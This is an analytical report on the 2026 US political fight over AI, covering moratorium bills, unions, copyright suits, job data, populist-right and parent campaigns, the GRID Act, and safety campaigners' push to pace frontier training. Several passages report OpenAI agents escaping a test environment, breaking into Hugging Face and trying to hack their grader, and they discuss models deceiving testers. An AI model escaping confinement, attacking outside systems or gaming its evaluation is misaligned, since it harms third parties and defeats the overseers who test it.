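Both versions went to committee. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) listed no further action on the Senate bill by the end of August. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine co-sponsors. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile investor commentary, counts 20 co-sponsors by early November, still a small minority of House Democrats.

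Sanders first called for a moratorium in December 2025, but by February he had failed to win over his fellow progressives (Lissner, *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*, 2026). When he introduced a bill to impose one, most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said he wouldn't "help hand the lead in AI to China" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

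Then more senior members of Congress backed a moratorium. *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* (Siegel, 2026) reports that Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a national moratorium in June. Two weeks after Democrats won both chambers in November, Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, and several colleagues held a press conference to demand one, according to *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had also called for a moratorium the week before.

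The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, which starts on January 3, 2027. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. President Trump champions data centers, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for the moratorium, it would still need many Republican votes.

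A hearing is more likely, because the House bill went first to the committee where Pallone is the senior Democrat. But Greg Landsman of Ohio, a Democrat on the same committee, is preparing a rival package. It would require data centers to pay for the power and grid equipment they need, disclose their water use and stop signing secrecy agreements with officials. *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026) reports that he told a conference federal regulators could fine companies up to $15 million a day for not covering their costs. In Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), the economist Matt Hasan called a national moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response" and distinguished lawmakers who want companies to cover their own costs from those prepared to stop construction. The first group is much larger,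 and Landsman's plan would give its members a bill to vote for.

### The building trades

Data centers need electricians, pipefitters, ironworkers and laborers, and the unions that represent them want the work. Their national leaders say membership is growing faster than they have ever seen (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*). Local branches are rushing to recruit apprentices, and technology companies are putting millions of dollars into training. The unions lobby for data centers in Congress and the statehouses. Their members also attend crowded council meetings to answer residents' complaints, which executives rarely do.

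This gives developers allies whom residents may know as neighbors. It also divides unions by what their members do for a living. A data center gives an electrician well-paid work now, while a call center worker fears how the models it runs will affect her job later. The electrician's gain is immediate and easy to count, so her union has more reason to fight for it. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez made union jobs a condition for ending their moratorium, but the building trades would have to stop work on current projects in exchange for better terms on future ones.

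The split showed in November 2026, in a fight over the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The act would speed up federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects. It would also make data center developers pay for the power and grid improvements they need, according to Greenwood (2026), *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*. The Senate passed it on November 19, with 14 Democrats joining the Republicans. The AFL-CIO championed the bill and scored senators on their votes, according to *Schumer Gives Trump a Legislative Victory*, a Truthdig opinion article that opposes the bill. The article claims that the building trades dominate the federation's decisions whenever construction jobs are at stake.

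That claim fits the AFL-CIO's behavior, though the article does not explain how the federation reached its position. The bill covers much more than data centers, and a union could want it for power lines or wind farms. Supporters said it did nothing to ease permits for data centers. Seven senior House Democrats called this "simply false" in a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *Key House Committee Democrats Urge No Vote on 'Fatally Flawed' Permitting Reform*, noting that the government was considering at least 17 data centers on federal land. House Republican leaders planned a vote for the week after Thanksgiving.

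### Contracts, strikes and workplace laws

Union members can limit AI at work through a collective agreement, a contract that binds their employer until it expires. In the best-known example, the Writers Guild of America struck Hollywood studios for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. It won a clause under which nothing an AI system writes counts as "literary material", the term on which writers' pay and credits depend. Without the clause, a studio could have generated a rough script and hired a writer at the lower rate for a rewrite. Studios remained free to use AI, but the clause removed much of the saving. Studios also have to tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated, and can't require writers to use AI. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train models on writers' scripts.

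Video game performers struck for nearly eleven months in 2024 and 2025, and gained the right to withhold consent during a strike for new digital replicas of their performances. East Coast dockworkers closed ports for three days in October 2024, then won a contract that bars fully automated equipment until 2030. Dockworkers have this leverage because goods pile up within days when they stop work.

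Most workers have no such power. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and only about one in seventeen in the private sector. Few programmers are union members, and coding is one of the AI industry's best markets. Union contracts can therefore protect particular occupations without much reducing the demand that pays for frontier models.

State and city laws also cover workers without a union. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and firing, and has barred discriminatory uses. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. California adopted a law on automated hiring and firing in September 2026, less than a year after Newsom vetoed a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone. Laws like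 those in Illinois and New York City govern how an employer chooses among people, but they don't prevent a company from closing a department because a model can do its work.

### Copyright suits

Novelists and illustrators mostly work for themselves, so they have no employer to strike against. But they own copyrights, and AI companies trained their models on enormous numbers of books and images without asking. Under US law, a court can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone willfully infringed. When a case covers hundreds of thousands of books, even a company with a good defense may not want to risk a trial.

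The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that training a model on books was fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. But he ruled that it didn't cover the more than seven million pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded to build a library. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. The settlement covered roughly 480,000 works, at about $3,000 each before legal fees. At the maximum rate, damages on those works could have exceeded $70 billion.

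The settlement equaled about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but by the third quarter of 2026 the company was earning the same amount in eight days. The settlement compensated authors for piracy, so it didn't set a price for training on their books. A company can avoid the same liability by buying and scanning the books, which costs far less.

A ruling that training itself needs permission would matter much more. Two days after Alsup's decision, another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had presented too little evidence. But he suggested that writers could win by showing that AI-generated books flood the market and reduce sales of their own. Neither ruling binds other courts. If writers did win on this point, companies would probably have to license books or stop training on them. The richest laboratories could afford licenses more easily than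 their smaller rivals, so a victory for writers might also strengthen the companies that the economic left considers too powerful.

### The evidence on jobs

In October 2025, Sanders's staff on a Senate committee estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They got the number by asking ChatGPT how much of each occupation's work machines could do. This makes it poor evidence of how many workers employers will replace, and it doesn't measure job losses so far.

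Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University have better data, from the large payroll company ADP. They compared employment in occupations that differ in how much of the work AI can do. In their first paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), they found that since late 2022 employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. In their August 2026 update, the gap for young workers was 19%.

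The 19% is a relative gap, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. If employment rose from 100 to 110 in less exposed jobs and fell from 100 to 89 in exposed ones, the gap would be 19%, but employment in exposed jobs would have fallen by only 11%. The update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, presents the gap as a problem for young workers in particular.

Other researchers also find little general displacement of workers. The Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived, and that some of the shift began before ChatGPT. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff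 and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, a result that suits their employer's interests. They also found tentative evidence, less favorable to the company, that employers had slowed hiring of young workers in exposed occupations.

The gap for young workers may have other causes. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, interest rates rose in 2022, and a tax change that year made software development more expensive. The Stanford study compared workers within the same company, which controls for anything that affected all of a company's staff equally. That method can't rule out causes that affected particular occupations, such as moving programming work abroad. Congress reversed most of the tax change in 2025 and interest rates have fallen from their peak, yet the gap was wider in 2026. This makes those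 two explanations less convincing, although hiring can take years to recover.

The two sets of findings are compatible because workers in their early twenties in exposed jobs are a small part of the labor force, so they could suffer a real loss without much effect on national unemployment. The evidence so far supports the economic left's worry about this group, but it doesn't show the mass unemployment that Casar's jobs program anticipates and that some expect would start a much stronger backlash. It also exposes a weakness in contracts, the unions' main tool, because they protect people who already have a job and much of the damage seems to fall on people whom employers never hired.

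## The populist right, religious groups and parents

President Trump champions data centers, but some of his most loyal supporters are campaigning against them. Amy Kremer founded Women for Trump and helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. In September 2026 she told protesters in a solidly Republican West Virginia county, "I'm not a sheep, I don't just blindly follow" (The Irish Times, *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI*, 2026). Trump has called fears about AI safety a "hoax" and described people who want to block data centers as "backwards and poor".

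### Why Trump supporters oppose his policy

Many conservatives distrusted technology companies long before ChatGPT. Social media platforms suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021 and removed posts that questioned official advice on COVID. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports Kremer's warning that "the same Big Tech billionaires who deplatformed President Trump" now want to develop dangerous AI without restrictions. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and the host of the *War Room* show, objects to the companies' wealth and power in terms that Bernie Sanders might use. "American citizens are not going to be supplicants to the oligarchs any more," he said in September. Both men have demanded a pause in AI development.

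Conservatives tend to talk about jobs in terms of dignity as well as wages. In a national advertising campaign by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, the narrator says "a machine can't take pride in a hard day's work" (*FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign*). The line shows what campaigners expect such voters to respond to. Still, if work matters for its own sake, a tax on AI companies can't fully compensate someone who loses her job, even if the government sends her a check for her full salary.

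Joe Allen, a former editor on *War Room*, has a religious objection. He attacks transhumanism, the belief that technology can free people from the limits of the human condition, because it treats human invention as superior to God's creation. Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas, saw the danger in a friend's relationship with an AI companion, which had nearly destroyed a marriage (Mickle, in *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum*). The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that promotes marriage, surveyed Americans under 40 in 2024. Only 1% said they had an AI friend, but a quarter thought AI could replace real-life romance. Michael Toscano of the institute has since joined Bannon in asking the government to test frontier models.

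Conservatives also object to outsiders deciding what a town must accept. The 13-point charter of Humans First, the group Kremer chairs, demands local control over where companies build and opposes using data centers for unconstitutional surveillance, according to Al Bayan's *قواعد ترامب تصطدم بعمالقة التقنية وتناهض «الذكاء الفائق»*. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, questions whether the product is worth the sacrifice. He welcomes AI in medical research and defense but complains that much of the electricity goes to "consumer-facing slop".

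### What religious bodies ask for

In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence. It describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than a form of it, because a person's intelligence also involves a body, relationships and a moral life. It says that AI should support workers' judgment instead of replacing it, that nobody should present AI as a person, and that regulators should watch for excessive surveillance. It also objects to a few companies holding so much power over the main AI applications.

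In his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace, Pope Francis asked governments to adopt a binding treaty on how AI is developed and used. His successor, Leo XIV, told cardinals in May 2025 that he chose his name partly because of Leo XIII, who wrote on workers' rights during the industrial revolution. Leo XIV said AI posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour".

American evangelicals have been less specific. In a 2023 resolution, the Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest Protestant denomination, called on government and industry leaders to develop, regulate and use AI with care, but it proposed no particular law. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders with ties to Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to him supporting AI that cures diseases and opposing autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody can control. None of these documents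 contains a call to halt data centers.

Churches may matter more as places where people already meet. Grayston hosted a discussion of AI at his church, spoke at others and helped write teaching materials for other clergy. Dozens of pastors signed an open letter to Trump that Humans First organized in May 2026. The signers wanted an executive order requiring safety tests of frontier models before release and compared the risks to those of nuclear material, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*.

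### Parents and chatbots

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on the app Character.AI. She sued the app's maker that October, in the first American case of its kind. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground and let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product. This made chatbot companies easier to sue, because a product's maker can be liable for a dangerous design.

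In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. The next month Garcia and Matthew Raine testified at a Senate hearing led by Republican Senator Josh Hawley. On Wilson's account, safety rules need someone to rouse the public, and bereaved parents can do this better than most people. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, soon introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages.

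States acted sooner than Congress. Since January 2026 California has required companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Families can sue over violations. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using many companion chatbots. Forty-four attorneys general, from both parties, warned AI companies in August 2025 that they would answer for harm to children, and Kentucky's Republican attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026. The company had already barred minors from open-ended chats. That same month, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

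Parents have won changes to AI products faster than most other opponents of AI. But a company can meet parents' demands with age checks, filters and settlements while it continues to train its next model.

### Humans First and the charge of astroturfing

Humans First says it speaks for Trump's base. Its spokesman, Chris Barron, predicted in Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* that "the president will understand what the base of his party wants." Critics call the group astroturf (a campaign by wealthy interests that poses as a popular movement) and say it is aligned with the left.

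Critics of Humans First are largely right about its origins. Two staff members of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, incorporated what became Humans First in January 2026, and the center lent it money to start. The center had received more than $10.5 million from a foundation backed by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The same foundation is Transformer's main funder. Kremer says her group has taken no money from Moskovitz. She told Transformer that the group hadn't repaid the center's loan and declined to say how large the loan was.

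Humans First began as a nonpartisan group with a left wing and a right wing. In April, a month after its public launch, it announced that it would become purely conservative, with Kremer as chair, and that its progressives would form their own organization. Jordan Schachtel, who writes The Dossier, called Kremer "window dressing" for the same donors. He also advises the Innovation Council, which spends money to promote Trump's AI agenda.

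In July, Humans First held protests around the country. A Fox News investigation, *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion* (Schmad, 2026), found that Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists had helped organize them. Several of the protests drew few people, according to Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), which relays the Fox findings.

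Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people at the protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, marching through rain and wildfire smoke against a local data center. They included Democrats and Republicans, and most of those interviewed knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Their anger was plainly real, but the protest is poor evidence that Humans First represents Trump voters, because the marchers would probably have opposed the data center without the group.

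Better evidence comes from the May letter, which more than 60 Trump loyalists signed, and from Kremer's staff, several of whom worked on Trump's campaigns. Humans First has shown that some committed Trump supporters reject his policy, but not how many. The group also doesn't seem to have reached the president. One source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had any "access, visibility, or influence" in the White House.

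### What Republican critics can do

Republican critics can threaten the re-election of politicians whom the left can't defeat. Where Republicans win every general election, officials have more to fear from the primary, where most voters are Republicans. Bart and Amy Snyder, Indiana farmers who call themselves "hard-core Republicans", funded a campaign to unseat three county officials who had supported a data center 300 yards from their home.

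Republicans in close races also moved away from Trump on AI before the November 2026 elections. His pollster, Tony Fabrizio, warned candidates in a leaked memo that unqualified support for more data centers was "a losing position". Mike Rogers, the Senate candidate Trump had endorsed in Michigan, said "we must slow down development of AI". In Texas, Ken Paxton promised to ban data centers on rural land and end their tax breaks. Tom Tiffany, the nominee for governor of Wisconsin, ran ads attacking his Democratic opponent for wanting the state to become an AI hub, according to Axios' *The new existential threat to AI*.

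Governors can do more than candidates, but DeSantis's experience in Florida shows how their party can restrain them. In May 2026 he signed a law covering data centers that draw at least 50 megawatts. It requires utilities to set rates that make each data center pay its full cost of service, requires water authorities to deny permits that would harm local supplies, and confirms that local governments may refuse to host data centers. He said at the signing that "you should not pay one more red cent for electricity" because of a data center (Turner (2026), in *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers*).

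But Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026) reports that the Florida House had rewritten the bill after talks with the White House. Miami Herald's *DeSantis signs bill creating guardrails for data centers in Florida* reports that legislators also dropped a ban on secrecy agreements under pressure from business. The final law lets local governments keep proposals secret for up to 12 months. The House blocked DeSantis's other proposal, an "AI Bill of Rights" that would have restricted the AI companies themselves. He called the data center law both "watered down" and "a pretty strong first step". Florida had no data centers of the largest scale when he signed it, so it will mainly affect proposals.

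In the Senate, Hawley used a subcommittee he chairs to investigate OpenAI. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September Hawley demanded documents and accused OpenAI of letting the tests continue although it knew the agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior". MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* notes that the outside researchers whose report he cited had not determined when OpenAI found out. Such an investigation can't stop a training run by itself, but it can expose what a company knew, which may help regulators and people who sue.

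Republican dissenters can also deprive their leaders of a majority, as they did in 2025 when they helped defeat a plan to override state AI laws. They will lose that power in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate after winning it in the 2026 elections, and Hawley will lose his chairmanship. But Democrats will be four votes short of what most bills need, so a few Republicans could decide whether an AI bill passes. Democrats also won the attorney general's office in five more states, including Texas, according to Lau and colleagues, so fewer Republicans will be able to sue AI companies on a state's behalf.

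### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill on power

In February 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act, or GRID Act. Hawley presented it as a way to write into law Trump's pledge that data centers wouldn't raise electricity bills, according to Axios' *Hawley circulating data center costs bill* (2026).

The U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026) would do more than make companies pay their share. Starting 180 days after the bill became law, private data centers that draw 20 megawatts or more would have to get all their power, including backup power, from sources separate from the grid. Existing sites could stay connected for up to ten years if the Secretary of Energy certified each year that they don't raise other customers' rates. A company whose data center did raise rates could still qualify by paying to offset the increase, for example through credits.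 The secretary would have to put households' rates ahead of those of other customers.

Companies would also have to disclose land purchases, expected water and power use, and any subsidies, which would end much of the secrecy that residents complain about. Anyone building a power plant for a data center would have to sign a project labor agreement, a union contract that sets terms for the whole job.

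The minimum penalty for staying on the grid illegally is $1 million a day. That is small for the largest companies. Amazon's capital spending averaged about $860 million a day in the third quarter. But few companies would plan to break a federal law for years, and complying would also be expensive. Developers would have to find turbines or other generators for every new site, and manufacturers already have long waiting lists. Delay is so costly for a data center that the wait could hurt developers more than the price of fuel. The bill doesn't restrict what companies may train once they have electricity.

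Like the moratorium bill, the GRID Act will lapse in January unless Congress passes it by then, but the permitting bill the Senate passed in November has a milder rule on power costs.

### Where the alliance with the left breaks

The left and the populist right cooperate best when they have a specific target. The Snyders support Trump, but Bart Snyder told Mickle, "If you're against data centers, we'll join forces." Republicans in Pennsylvania and West Virginia have worked with Democrats to limit AI surveillance. In March 2026 faith groups, unions, progressives and conservative media figures issued a joint declaration on AI after meeting in New Orleans. A spokesman for the Future of Life Institute, which convened the groups, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Bannon, Sanders, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader "fighting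 for the same thing".

The declaration avoids many of its signers' disagreements by staying general. They can all support "Accountability for AI companies" while disagreeing about whether that means lawsuits, a federal regulator or Sanders's plan for the public to own half of each big company. They might also disagree about energy. The GRID Act would push data centers toward private power plants, many of which would burn gas, whereas Sanders's moratorium could end only when new data centers no longer worsened climate change.

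Immigration divides them more sharply. Humans First's October platform combined AI safeguards with visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*), but some people at its July protest in Gilroy, California, carried signs against the federal immigration police. Before the Kenilworth protest, progressives wrote to ask the local organizer whether Humans First supported things they opposed. Kremer gave a similar reason for splitting the group, saying "our lexicon is different".

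Party loyalty could damage the opposition more than any of these disputes. *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (Teirstein and Yoder) quotes Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch, who remembers many Republicans opposing fracking, the extraction of gas by forcing liquid into rock, at first. "Then it slowly became a partisan issue," he says, and only five states now ban it. The same could happen with data centers if Republican voters come to see opposition as a Democratic cause, which is more likely now that Democrats have won Congress. It hadn't happened by late November, when Hawley, whose own bill would have let companies keep building, joined the calls for a national moratorium.

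## AI safety campaigners and laboratory employees

AI safety campaigners want governments to limit the training of frontier models, regardless of where the computers are or who pays for their electricity. There are fewer of them than residents who fight data centers. But some of the people who build the models, including the chief executive of Anthropic, accept much of the campaigners' argument, which gives the campaigners an authority that other opponents lack.

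### The argument for limiting training

Campaigners differ on the details, but most of them would accept something like this:

1. Companies are trying to build AI that surpasses people at almost every mental task, and they may succeed.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system does what its makers intend, so it may escape human control.
3. Losing control of it could be catastrophic and irreversible.
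4. A company that stops alone will fall behind others that carry on, so no company can safely stop by itself.
5. Governments must therefore limit the training of the most capable models, at least until someone knows how to control them.

The second premise depends on how developers make models. Engineers don't write a model's behavior line by line, and a model can score well in training without learning the goal its developers intended. Researchers call the problem of giving AI the intended goals "alignment". Campaigners' best evidence that it remains unsolved is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The incident shows that current training can produce agents with badly wrong aims. It is weaker evidence that people couldn't stop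 a more capable system, since these agents did little damage.

Optimists expect engineers to find and fix such failures, as they have with aircraft and power stations. Campaigners answer that testing stops working once a model is clever enough to show testers what they want to see. A researcher quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* expects models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully". Much of the disagreement is about whether testing will keep working, which remains unsettled. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), are close to certain of disaster. Someone who puts the chance at 5% could also want limits, because the loss would be so large.

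The fourth premise describes a prisoner's dilemma, a comparison drawn in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose two laboratories both put the chance of disaster at 10% if they race. If one slows down alone, the chance might fall to 9%, and it loses its customers to the other. If both slow down, the chance might fall to 3%, and neither loses customers to the other. So each may be willing to slow down only if the other does.

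Campaigners focus on training because a model can do harm before anyone releases it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so a rule about public release would have applied too late to stop them. Training is also easier to police than most software, since a frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips in a few very large buildings. But a national limit doesn't stop other countries from overtaking the one that adopts it, just as a company can be overtaken by its rivals, so most campaigners also want a treaty.

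### From a ban to a slower pace

Stop AI, an activist group formed in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, wants to ban artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a narrower ban, "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", until there is strong public support for the work and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. They included Steve Bannon and the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

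A ban on superintelligence is hard to apply because a company may not know what a training run will produce until the run has finished. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by the London-based campaign group ControlAI to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, would therefore also prohibit things that inspectors could identify sooner, such as AI that improves other AI at machine speed.

PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants "a temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems". An international agency would then allow training only where developers could guarantee safety. The pause would take effect sooner than the Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition on superintelligence. A company could argue that its next model would fall short of superintelligence and train it under the prohibition, but PauseAI's proposal would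 require it to stop now. The pause could also last a very long time, because engineers can rarely guarantee that a complex system is safe.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would both ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Sanders wants prison terms of 20 years for people who develop superintelligence.

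The mildest demand is for "pacing". In *How to pace the US frontier*, the research group AI Futures Project uses the term to mean controlling when anyone in a given country or group of countries may develop AI above a chosen level of ability. Laboratories would still train models, but more slowly and with outsiders checking their work. Most support inside the laboratories is for pacing.

### The employees' letter

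On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that models might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they didn't call for a pause. They left open whether anyone should use the tools to slow development.

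That caution helps explain why such senior people signed. The signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By early August it had 1,324 signers, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

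The signers are still a small minority, since Google alone employs well over 100,000 people. Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 withheld their names, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the day. Executives risked little by signing because the letter committed their companies to nothing. In *We Should Slow Down* (2026), an engineer who missed the chance to sign because he was on vacation worried that competition and debt drive the two leading companies.

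In September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety urged the laboratories to coordinate with each other. In their letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), they called coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. This was an odd request from legislators, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law.

### Amodei's essays and the replies

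Amodei raised the same legal problem on September 12 in "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what badly aligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

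In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and none did. Amodei says a pause "made little sense" then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which is the only step Anthropic committed to taking. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where antitrust law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

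Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed to admit evaluators, but said companies could start without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported evaluators too, but insisted that no "handful of entities" should control AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own plan for a standards body that would test models before release (Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*).

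Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). This concedes very little to campaigners, who worry about models before their release. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, told a conference "Run as fast as you can" (Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026)). President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The chief executives agreed most readily on evaluators, which don't by themselves slow development.

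On November 30 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a law that would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of dangerous models. Under his proposal, a much more capable new model couldn't help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic delayed training its next model and adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days (Parekh 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

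People who want a halt found Anthropic's offer to slow down feeble. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says the new offer amounts to slowing to 85 km/h when the driver needs to stop. The comparison is fair if the edge is close and nobody can see it, but Amodei thinks researchers can learn where the danger lies by studying the models they build along the way.

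He also objects that authoritarian states might get there first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. His answer would show how much of his disagreement with PauseAI is about China.

### What campaigners and employees can do

The campaigners' main asset is expert authority. In 2023 Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Most legislators cannot judge the technical argument themselves, so they look at who is making it. Expert authority is less persuasive when experts disagree, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, dismisses the danger.

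ControlAI presents the experts' warnings to legislators individually. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. In September 2026, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, though such bills rarely pass without the government's support. In the United States, the political network Public First also spends money on elections.

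Employees have information that outsiders lack. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in 2024 that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns publicly, The Hill reported. California has since protected laboratory employees who report catastrophic risks. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. It reported that some employees wanted their companies to stop development immediately, and that several thought executives had lost touch with the risks. The public can't easily check such claims, since the models are unreleased and most of the sources are anonymous.

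An employee can also resign. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that it and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Jon Benton had left shortly before and accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety". Their departures made news just before Amodei's first essay. But a single resignation removes a critic from the company, which may replace him with someone less worried.

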